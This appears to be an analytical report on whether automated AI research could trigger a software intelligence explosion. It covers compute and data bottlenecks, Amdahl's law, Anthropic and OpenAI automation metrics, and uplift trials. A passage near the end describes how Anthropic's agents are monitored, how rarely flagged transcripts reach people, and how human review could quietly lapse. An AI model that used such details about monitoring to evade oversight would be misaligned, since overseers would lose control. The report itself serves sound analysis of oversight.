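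One proposal is for laboratories to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, although AI labour could replace some of the human labour in the trial. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

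### How large an experiment has to be

The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose that software becomes twice as efficient. Training a model of a given ability then takes half as many chips, so the same chips allow twice as many experiments. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to the production function double, so the pace of research doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling on that pace rises as software improves, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1.

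But the company will probably use the same efficiency gain to train a better frontier model. If an experiment is informative only when the test model keeps up with the frontier model, it takes as many chips as before. The number of experiments then stays the same while the number of researchers grows, so the ceiling applies in full.

Chan and colleagues accept that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they find it unclear whether experiments will need this. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson identifies a similar crux, namely whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

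Small experiments can often replace large ones, since researchers already extrapolate from very small models. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a company with equal compute for research and training can run one experiment at full scale, or a thousand if models a thousandth of the size are informative enough. This fixed gain does not remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments can keep growing on the same chips only if researchers keep finding ways to learn from models that are ever smaller relative to frontier models.

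Some improvements may also not show up in small tests. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes whose benefit increases with training compute. A laboratory might reject such a change after testing it on a small model, or have too little compute to benefit from it. In a later essay, Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. This would halve r, reducing an estimate of 1.4 to 0.7. Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

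The same history also has a more hopeful interpretation. Companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs while they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies with a fixed stock of chips might search for such algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how much such a search could find.

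Forethought's main evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't require near-frontier experiments is also historical. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near their size. Forethought argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

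This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, in which only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the research workforce grew quickly over the same years and may have made up for the missing experiments. The worldwide total may also be the wrong number to use. A company whose research compute stays at a constant multiple of the compute for its largest run can keep running the same number of experiments at, say, a thousandth of that run's size.

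Better researchers might also need fewer experiments. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would advance if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. Studies of labour and machinery in factories leave out such gains because they count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and choosing experiments better can save only a limited amount of compute. If nine out of ten experiments fail, perfect foresight would let the same compute produce at most ten times as many successful experiments, because those experiments still have to run.

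Forethought also points out that AI companies can choose research that suits their resources. They could improve scaffolding, for example, which may need no large training runs. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that the whole economy adapts in this way. Firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but over time they invent methods that depend less on scarce equipment. Fast AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

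This argument holds only if the alternative kinds of research can produce enough progress, and early evidence on AI-led optimisation is discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. Each 1 per cent gain by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents' first gains cost less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on AI labour and chips. Experiments on such a small model are cheap, so the agents were probably held back by a lack of good ideas rather than a lack of chips. The result comes from a single run, and better agents may make more progress.

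Forethought finds a maximum speed of progress below ten times the present one implausible and doubts one below 30 times. It argues that a company that suddenly had trillions of superhuman researchers could improve every piece of its software and stop every unpromising test early. These are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower limit. In 2025, it estimated an overall chance of 10 to 40 per cent that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. This would be a much larger explosion than three years of progress in a single year.

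### Researchers that run on chips

Labour and compute have so far been separate inputs in the production function, but AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. In an automated laboratory, AI labour, experiments, training the next model and serving paying customers all draw on the same stock of compute.

Suppose a company divides its research chips between AI researchers and experiments, and the two have equal weights with ρ = 0. Raising the researchers' share from 10 to 20 per cent doubles AI labour and cuts experiments by only a ninth, so research speeds up by a third. Raising it from 40 to 80 per cent also doubles AI labour, but it cuts experiments by two thirds and slows research by about 18 per cent. If ρ were negative, such a deep cut to experiments would slow research even more.

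Running AI researchers on less compute would free some chips for experiments, but this gain is limited too. If half of the chips run AI researchers, reducing the compute they need to zero would at most double the compute for experiments. The ceiling rises in proportion to that compute, so at ρ = −0.2 and equal weights it would go from 32 to 64.

A company could also free up chips for experiments by making its largest training run smaller and relying on better algorithms to maintain the model's quality. The experiments could then be smaller too and still be close to the frontier. But the company would give up some capability it could have had, which may be hard to accept when rivals are training larger models.

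Outsiders have only partial knowledge of how companies divide their chips. OpenAI devoted an estimated 90 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 to experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite 2026 studies that found similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. Final training runs therefore seem to take a minority of research compute at several developers. The share of compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding has grown a hundredfold, which is a rapid shift toward AI labour, but without knowing the starting level, outsiders can't tell whether AI labour has begun to displace experiments.

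*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research and notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but it leaves the division of compute among its different uses to future work. Until someone models that division, estimates of how many AI researchers a company could run are poor guides to how many it would want to run.

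### Data

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data scarcity. A developer may need more text of a kind it already has (quantity), better examples of skills its models partly have (quality), or examples of skills missing from the data (coverage).

The most familiar concern about data is its quantity. AI systems have learned mainly from internet text and expert demonstrations, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. But a software-driven explosion does not require ever more text, because it depends on better algorithms, including ones that learn the same things from less data. Researchers can also reuse a dataset in many experiments.

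The quality of data may matter more than the quantity. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data. If so, past gains in efficiency partly reflect human effort that AI systems would have to replace. Companies filter out poor text, pay specialists for demonstrations and build practice tasks out of software that people have written. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Such methods work well until AI systems surpass the people who supply the examples. After that, the systems have to produce data better than any that exists.

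In mathematics and programming, AI models can already learn to some extent from their own attempts, using those that pass a computer's check. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so people can set problems that they could not solve themselves. Much of AI research has the same advantage, because an AI agent can change the training code, run it and measure whether the model learned faster.

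A computer can test a program in seconds, while a biology experiment with cells or patients can take weeks or years, and the result may still be ambiguous. Chan and colleagues expect that progress in fields like biology might have to rely more on this slower and more expensive feedback. This would not stop AI systems from improving at AI research, but it could leave them far better at programming than at developing medicines. A monitor who judged progress by its effects in biology would notice an intelligence explosion late.

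A shortage of training examples could delay the full automation of AI research, because there is a lot of data about finished code but little about how good researchers choose among ideas. Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax" that would come later. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations and pieces of code. When AI systems invent something to replace it, no such examples will exist, and AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill. AI systems that match human researchers on familiar methods may therefore fall behind them on the systems' own inventions, at least for a while.

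AI systems could write the missing library, or find algorithms that learn from fewer examples. Forethought expects data problems to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. In its example, one step takes six months instead of four, and the next takes six weeks instead of one month. Each step is 50 per cent longer, but the second is still much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

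The example works because the handicap is the same at every step. If each generation of AI systems had to solve problems that are harder to check than the last, the handicap would grow and could cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to think it would stay constant, chiefly that the human examples run out only once, but no measurements from research beyond the human level exist to test this.

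Solving the data problem with AI-generated data would make the compute problem worse. Human experts produce demonstrations without using a laboratory's chips, while AI systems have to think at length, make many attempts and discard most of them, all on chips that could have run experiments. As human data becomes less useful, generating a replacement could leave a laboratory short of compute.

### When compute would bind more tightly

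Companies now add both chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In a software-driven explosion only labour would grow, so compute would become the scarcer input. At ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, 1 per cent more compute raises the pace of research by 0.5 per cent now, and would raise it by 0.8 per cent with a thousand times the labour.

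Compute would limit an intelligence explosion more than it limits research now if useful experiments must be run at close to frontier scale, or if the best new ideas help only in larger training runs. The shortage would be worse if running AI researchers and generating synthetic data used many of the chips. A government could then limit the explosion by limiting the supply of chips, although a high limit could still allow a dangerous amount of progress before it was reached.

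Compute could limit research less than it does today if small experiments remain informative as the frontier advances. A tenfold gain in efficiency would then allow ten times as many experiments on the same chips, about the same increase that two years of growth in the chip supply provides now. Freezing the number of chips would therefore do little to stop the acceleration.

Laboratories' experiment logs contain the evidence that would show whether compute for experiments limits automated AI research. Each time a company trains a large model, it learns which of its small tests predicted the result correctly. If the smallest reliable test uses a smaller fraction of the frontier run's compute with each generation of models, compute is becoming less of a bottleneck. If the fraction stays constant, compute will probably limit what an automated workforce can do.

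## The share of research that AI does and the part left to people

Even with plenty of chips, an automated laboratory could go no faster than the work that still needs people allows. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes this kind of limit. Suppose that AI takes over a share *f* of the working time in a project and does that part instantly. The remaining share, 1−f, takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by at most

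1/(1−f)

If AI does a share *f* of the research instantly, the project can go at most 1/(1−*f*) times as fast. That limit is five if *f* is 80 per cent and about 1.35 if *f* is 26 per cent. If AI instead does its share *s* times as fast as before, the speed-up is lower, at 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Share of working time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
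|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

According to figures that Anthropic published in 2026, its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's new code and "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D. Neither figure is a share of working time, so neither can be used in the formula.

### Shares of code, tasks and time

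Suppose an engineer spends a third of her week writing code. If AI wrote all of it instantly, she would work 1.5 times as fast, because planning, meetings and reading results would take as long as before. AI's share of the code can also rise without saving her any time. If she still writes the 100 lines a day that matter, and an AI agent adds 400 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 80 per cent but her own work takes as long as before.

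A high share of AI-written code shows little about how much more productive engineers have become, according to a post on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The post guesses that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. If AI instead took over work that had filled 90 per cent of engineers' time, Amdahl's law would allow up to a tenfold gain.

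The share of tasks that AI automates can also overstate how much it speeds up research. If a 40-hour week consists of nine one-hour tasks and one 31-hour task, automating the nine short tasks covers 90 per cent of the tasks but less than a quarter of the time. The week's work then gets done at most 1.3 times as fast. People also have to explain a task to an AI agent and check the result, so even a task that AI does almost entirely by itself takes some human time.

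The formula uses the share of the old working week that AI has taken over. Asking researchers how they spend their time today would not give this share either. Once AI has taken over 80 per cent of the old week, the remaining fifth expands to fill the new one, and researchers will report spending nearly all their time on work that AI cannot do.

Amdahl's law also works in reverse, as a check on claims about productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll in which 130 members of the company's research teams compared their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was a fourfold gain, which would require AI to save at least three quarters of the old working time. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR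 has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### When automation could outrun its bottlenecks

The ceiling that Amdahl's law puts on the speed-up is fixed only while the human share of the work is fixed. If people do 20 per cent of the work and that share halves every year, the ceiling rises from 5 times to 10, 20 and then 40. If nothing else held research back, its pace could double every year, even though people would be a bottleneck throughout.

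Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek analyze such a race in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). They consider research on both software and hardware, where an advance in one field can help the other. In Chan and colleagues' summary, fast enough automation of both fields could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

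For the pace of research to keep rising, automation has to keep advancing. If it stopped at 95 per cent of the working time, research could go at most 20 times faster, which would fit a year's research into about 18 days. Each halving of the human share is also likely to be harder than the last. Going from 80 to 90 per cent means automating half of the work that AI could not do before, and going from 90 to 95 per cent means automating half of what is left.

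The result also gives less support to a software-driven intelligence explosion than to one that includes hardware, because it relies on automation in both fields. It does not show that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

A laboratory might also be able to change its work so that it depends less on people. Amdahl's law assumes that every project requires the same mix of tasks as before. If a senior researcher used to spend a week choosing the best of ten ideas, AI agents could instead test all ten. This replaces scarce human judgement with plentiful AI labour but requires about ten times as many experiments, so the laboratory could end up short of compute for experiments instead of people.

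### Who wrote the code

In May 2026, Anthropic could trace to Claude more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into its production codebase, the shared code that its systems run on. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic says that its tracing method has gaps and that the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the code by hand.

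The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used the higher number in its headline about the June report. A reader who saw one figure in the spring and the other in the summer might think Claude had taken over more of the work, when only the definition had changed.

Both figures cover the company's code in general, not only the code for AI research. They also give a line of routine code the same weight as a line that changes how a model learns. Anthropic's second measure, the amount of code merged per engineer, has the same defect. That amount stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the measure counts the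 quantity of code and not its quality.

One of Anthropic's own examples shows why estimates of time saved can also mislead. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without AI, so they made its system more reliable without saving anyone four years of work. Counting those years as saved labour would greatly exaggerate how much faster research had become.

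Google makes many kinds of software, including a search engine and phone software, so AI's share of its code would reveal even less about AI research than Anthropic's figure does. Chan and colleagues quote a more relevant statement from Google, which said that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This confirms that use is widespread, but it doesn't specify the degrees, which an outsider would need to know.

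### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which measures research work itself on Epoch AI's scale of six automation levels. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the key definitions. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task while a person directs it closely. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without any human involvement.

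Epoch AI developed the scale for a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, which it compiled from existing research and brainstorming. It used its own judgement to rate how far current AI systems automate each task, and it describes the list as a first attempt that may contain mistakes. Anthropic applied the levels to its actual work, which it reconstructed from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings.

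By these ratings, the share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. That month, more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March instead of February, which makes it slightly steeper. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the series goes back to August 2025. Anthropic believes that other laboratories could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it.

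The index can rise more steeply than Claude's abilities do. If many tasks were just below the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement could push them all across it within a few months, and each would then count in full. The next tasks might be much further from the boundary, in which case the index would level off while Claude kept improving.

The headline figure may also describe the less important part of the time saved. Suppose the index measures shares of working time, and a task now takes a tenth of the old time at level 4 and half of it at level 3. With 26 per cent of the work at level 4, 64 per cent at level 3 and 10 per cent below that, the whole would take about 45 per cent of the old time, a speed-up of 2.2. If level 3 saved only a fifth of the time, the speed-up would fall to about 1.6. The result depends heavily on how much time people save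 when they direct AI closely, which the index does not measure.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They are good evidence that Claude does more of the work, but they don't show that development is faster. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic intends the measurements to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor entirely by itself. They are a poor guide to how near the company is to full automation, because the last few tasks could take longer to automate than all the others, so a laboratory with 26 per cent of its work at level 4 may be less than 26 per cent of the way there.

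The records and the ratings could also introduce errors. An AI agent leaves a written trace of nearly everything it does, but a researcher may change a project's direction in a conversation that nobody writes down, so a sample of written records could miss some of the most important human work. When Anthropic replaces the model that does the rating, the new one may rate the same work differently. An outside evaluator could test for both problems by interviewing the people behind a random sample of tasks and rating the tasks independently.

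### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in the same month, and Fortune (2026) described it as unusually granular. OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

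By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. This ratio measures how much AI labour OpenAI uses, but not how much research that labour replaces. An hour that an agent spends watching a training run counts the same as an hour spent solving a hard problem. One researcher can also have four or more agents running at once, and some of them may repeat work or produce nothing useful.

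Individual use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, wrote that coding agents took off in 2026 at OpenAI "like pretty much everyone else". Growing use alone is therefore not a sign that AI is automating research in particular.

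OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort tasks by how long they would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These figures leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably excludes many of the most open-ended ones, where even a person would find it hard to judge whether the agent succeeded. They also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The "interventions" also vary greatly in how much human time they use, from a one-line correction to an hour of work to rescue the project.

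The intern claim is compatible with all this help because its definition includes human direction. But the definition covers tasks of up to a few days, while OpenAI's statement about interventions covers tasks of less than a day. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. The claim is plausible for a system that does much of a researcher's routine work, but outsiders would need the results for multi-day tasks to check it.

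OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Researchers now ask one another for less help. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

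Planning makes up a tiny share of the text the agents produced, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and an agent may need thousands of lines to implement an idea but only one sentence to recommend it. If people began to follow such recommendations without much thought, AI would be making the decisions, but the share of its text devoted to planning would hardly change.

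### Research judgement

Both companies say that people still choose what to work on. Anthropic distinguishes this from running an experiment that someone has already specified, which Claude can do as well as skilled people or better. In one of its tests, Claude has to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so they do not translate into faster training of real models.

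In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude more freedom, asking a group of agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. They proposed and designed all the experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

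AI has an advantage on problems with a clear score, since an agent can try many approaches and keep whatever raises the score. Choosing a problem offers no such feedback. Anthropic tried to test this kind of judgement with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

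Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, so these numbers do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The comparison between models is more informative, and it suggests that their judgement about next steps is improving. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time, which suggests that following Claude's advice throughout would often make the work worse. A useful advisor would also have to recognize when the researcher is already right.

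Research from outside the companies also offers some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI was, in some situations, better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. They also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that AI can complete the whole process, but not that the research was important, because workshops usually have a lower standard than the main conference.

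When METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, it also looked at how much AI can do alone. According to Globaia's summary, AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". This finding helps to interpret the index, because Claude can lead a quarter of the work without leading the parts that matter most for the next model. Whether research has become faster is a separate question.

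Anthropic had relied on much thinner evidence in its February 2026 risk report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that the company's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

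Opinions differ on how much it matters if AI never acquires good judgement. Anthropic argues that great new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could then set directions, which is a small share of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions took 5 per cent of the old working time, research could become up to 20 times faster without any improvement in AI's judgement.

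This calculation assumes that people can direct twenty times as many projects as well as they direct one. A researcher who chooses among a few experiments a week has time to study each result before planning the next. With twenty times as many results, the choices are likely to get worse, and bad choices waste experiment compute. In METR's test on NanoGPT, agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, which is weak evidence that cheap labour and experiments may not be enough when good ideas run out. Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, which makes choosing well more valuable.

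### Human review

Before code enters a shared codebase, another engineer normally checks it for mistakes. Anthropic reports that this step has become a new bottleneck, which it describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. If engineers used to spend a tenth of their time reviewing code and now merge eight times as much, reading each line as carefully as before will take 80 per cent of their previous working hours. It will take longer if AI-written code is harder to follow.

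Better code would reduce the burden, and Anthropic's staff think Claude's code has improved. Many of them believe it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agree. But passing automatic tests is not enough to make code acceptable. SWE-bench is a standard test of fixing bugs in real software. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that many of the AI solutions that pass this test would not be good enough for the projects they are meant to fix.

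Anthropic now has Claude check each proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so an AI reviewer adds protection when it works alongside people. It is less reassuring as a replacement for them, because it would have missed the other two thirds. A Claude reviewer may also share some blind spots with the Claude agent that wrote the code.

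Supervising the agents themselves creates the same shortage of human attention. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions analysed that month. A second system examines the agents' activity afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Human reviewers therefore depend almost entirely on automated systems to select the right cases.

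Unlike a shortage of chips, human review is a limit that a company can remove at any time, by merging code that nobody has read. Competition gives it a reason to do so. Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code and only review it. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Reviewers could then keep approving work that they understand less and less. One Anthropic employee has already described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

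If a company required staff to understand the work before it goes ahead, human review would be a lasting limit on the pace of research. Without such a rule, that limit can disappear unannounced, and outsiders would see only that the company was producing more. An examiner with access to the code repository could notice earlier. If each reviewer approves more changes over time and spends less time on each, either the checks have become more efficient or people have stopped checking. The examiner can find out which by asking reviewers to explain the changes they approved.

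## Measuring acceleration from inside a laboratory

A laboratory with complete records of its code changes, experiments and agent hours may still not know whether AI is speeding up its research. It would have to compare its progress with what it would have achieved in the same months without AI, and no record of that exists. Its rate of progress also changes as the company hires people, buys chips and starts different projects, and as further improvements get harder to find.

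Laboratories rely on indirect measures. They ask staff or run trials to estimate uplift, which is how much more productive AI help makes people. They also check whether new models improve faster than the earlier trend predicts. An uplift figure doesn't measure how much faster the research as a whole is going, and laboratories can't tell from a jump in capability alone what caused it.

### Four meanings of uplift

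In an example adapted from METR (2026), a researcher works 40 hours a week and, before AI, spent half of them on research plans and half on programs. A plan took one hour and a program took five, so a week produced 20 plans and four programs. With AI, a program takes one hour, and the same split of time produces 20 plans and 20 programs. METR assumes that the value of the work is the square root of the product of the number of plans and the number of programs, so each extra program adds less value than the last unless the number of plans also grows.

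Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four notions of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company measuring its researchers' uplift would get a different number for each notion.

| Notion | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it | 2.2 |
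| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many similar people the company would need without AI | 4 |
| Current work acceleration | How many times as long this week's work would take without AI | 3 |
| Fraction of work done by AI | For instance, AI's share of the lines of code | 90% |

The value of a week's work rises from about 8.9 to 20, so the serial figure is 2.2. The parallel figure is higher because new staff duplicate one another's work. If doubling the staff makes research only 1.5 times as productive, the company needs about four times as many people to match a 2.2-fold gain. Without AI, this week's plans and programs would take 120 hours instead of 40, so current work acceleration is 3. The 90 per cent figure is an assumption about who types the code, and it can't be converted into any of the other three figures.

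Timing the researcher on the old workload gives yet another answer. Twenty plans and four programs now take 24 hours, a 1.7-fold speedup. METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, uplift is lowest when measured on old tasks, highest on new tasks, and in between when measured by value. Measuring on old tasks misses the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while measuring on new tasks includes work that wouldn't have been worth the time it took before AI.

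The gap can be very large. In another of METR's examples, an academic spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take 3.9 times as long, but the academic may have gained very little because the website hardly matters. Employees who say that AI has made them four times as productive could mean something like this, or that their company is getting four times as much useful research out of them.

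### The fourfold claim

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which included the fourfold gain in productivity that staff had reported. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* records that Anthropic took this figure seriously and called it consistent with its own experience of the model. Yet Anthropic estimated that overall AI progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times as much uplift.

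The figure came from an informal, voluntary Slack poll of staff. They chose from set options, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic later cautioned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable, especially since many employees had moved into different kinds of work. Limiting the question to core team projects should have excluded some low-effort extra work, but it may also have excluded planning and coordination, where AI probably helps less.

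Greenblatt thinks a fourfold serial acceleration is very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If he came to believe the fourfold figure, he would cut his median forecast for AI matching people at AI R&D from five years to two and a half. He also objects that Anthropic didn't make clear what its number meant, even though it was almost the only direct public evidence about a model that outsiders could not try.

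To convert labour acceleration into progress, Greenblatt assumes that the pace of algorithmic research is

(serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This is the production function with ρ equal to 0, so limited compute slows the work but doesn't cap its speed. If compute stays the same, a fourfold labour acceleration makes algorithmic research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

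He considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too. Repeating the calculation with them shows how much depends on this choice:

| Exponent for labour | Algorithmic research at 4× labour | Overall progress at 4× labour | Overall progress at 1.55× labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
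| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

If the fourfold estimate of uplift is right, overall progress could be anywhere from a third faster to slightly more than twice as fast, depending on the exponent. If the estimate of 1.55 is right, the speed-up is small whatever the exponent. Better measurement of uplift would therefore be very useful.

Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take about 40-fold uplift is hard to reconcile with this model. It would need an exponent of about 0.25, below Greenblatt's whole range. At 0.55, a 40-fold acceleration would make progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts the formula only for changes of less than 30-fold. Anthropic may believe that compute limits research much more tightly than he does, or it may expect a poll answer of 40 to correspond to a far smaller real gain. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders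 review it.

### Self-reports and trials

The best-known evidence against relying on self-reports comes from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed that AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

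The slowdown no longer applies, since coding agents have improved greatly. The more lasting finding is that skilled people thought AI was speeding them up on work they knew well when it was slowing them down.

A repeat of the trial shows why nobody has a reliable current figure. METR began it in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these numbers probably understate the real gain, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred others.

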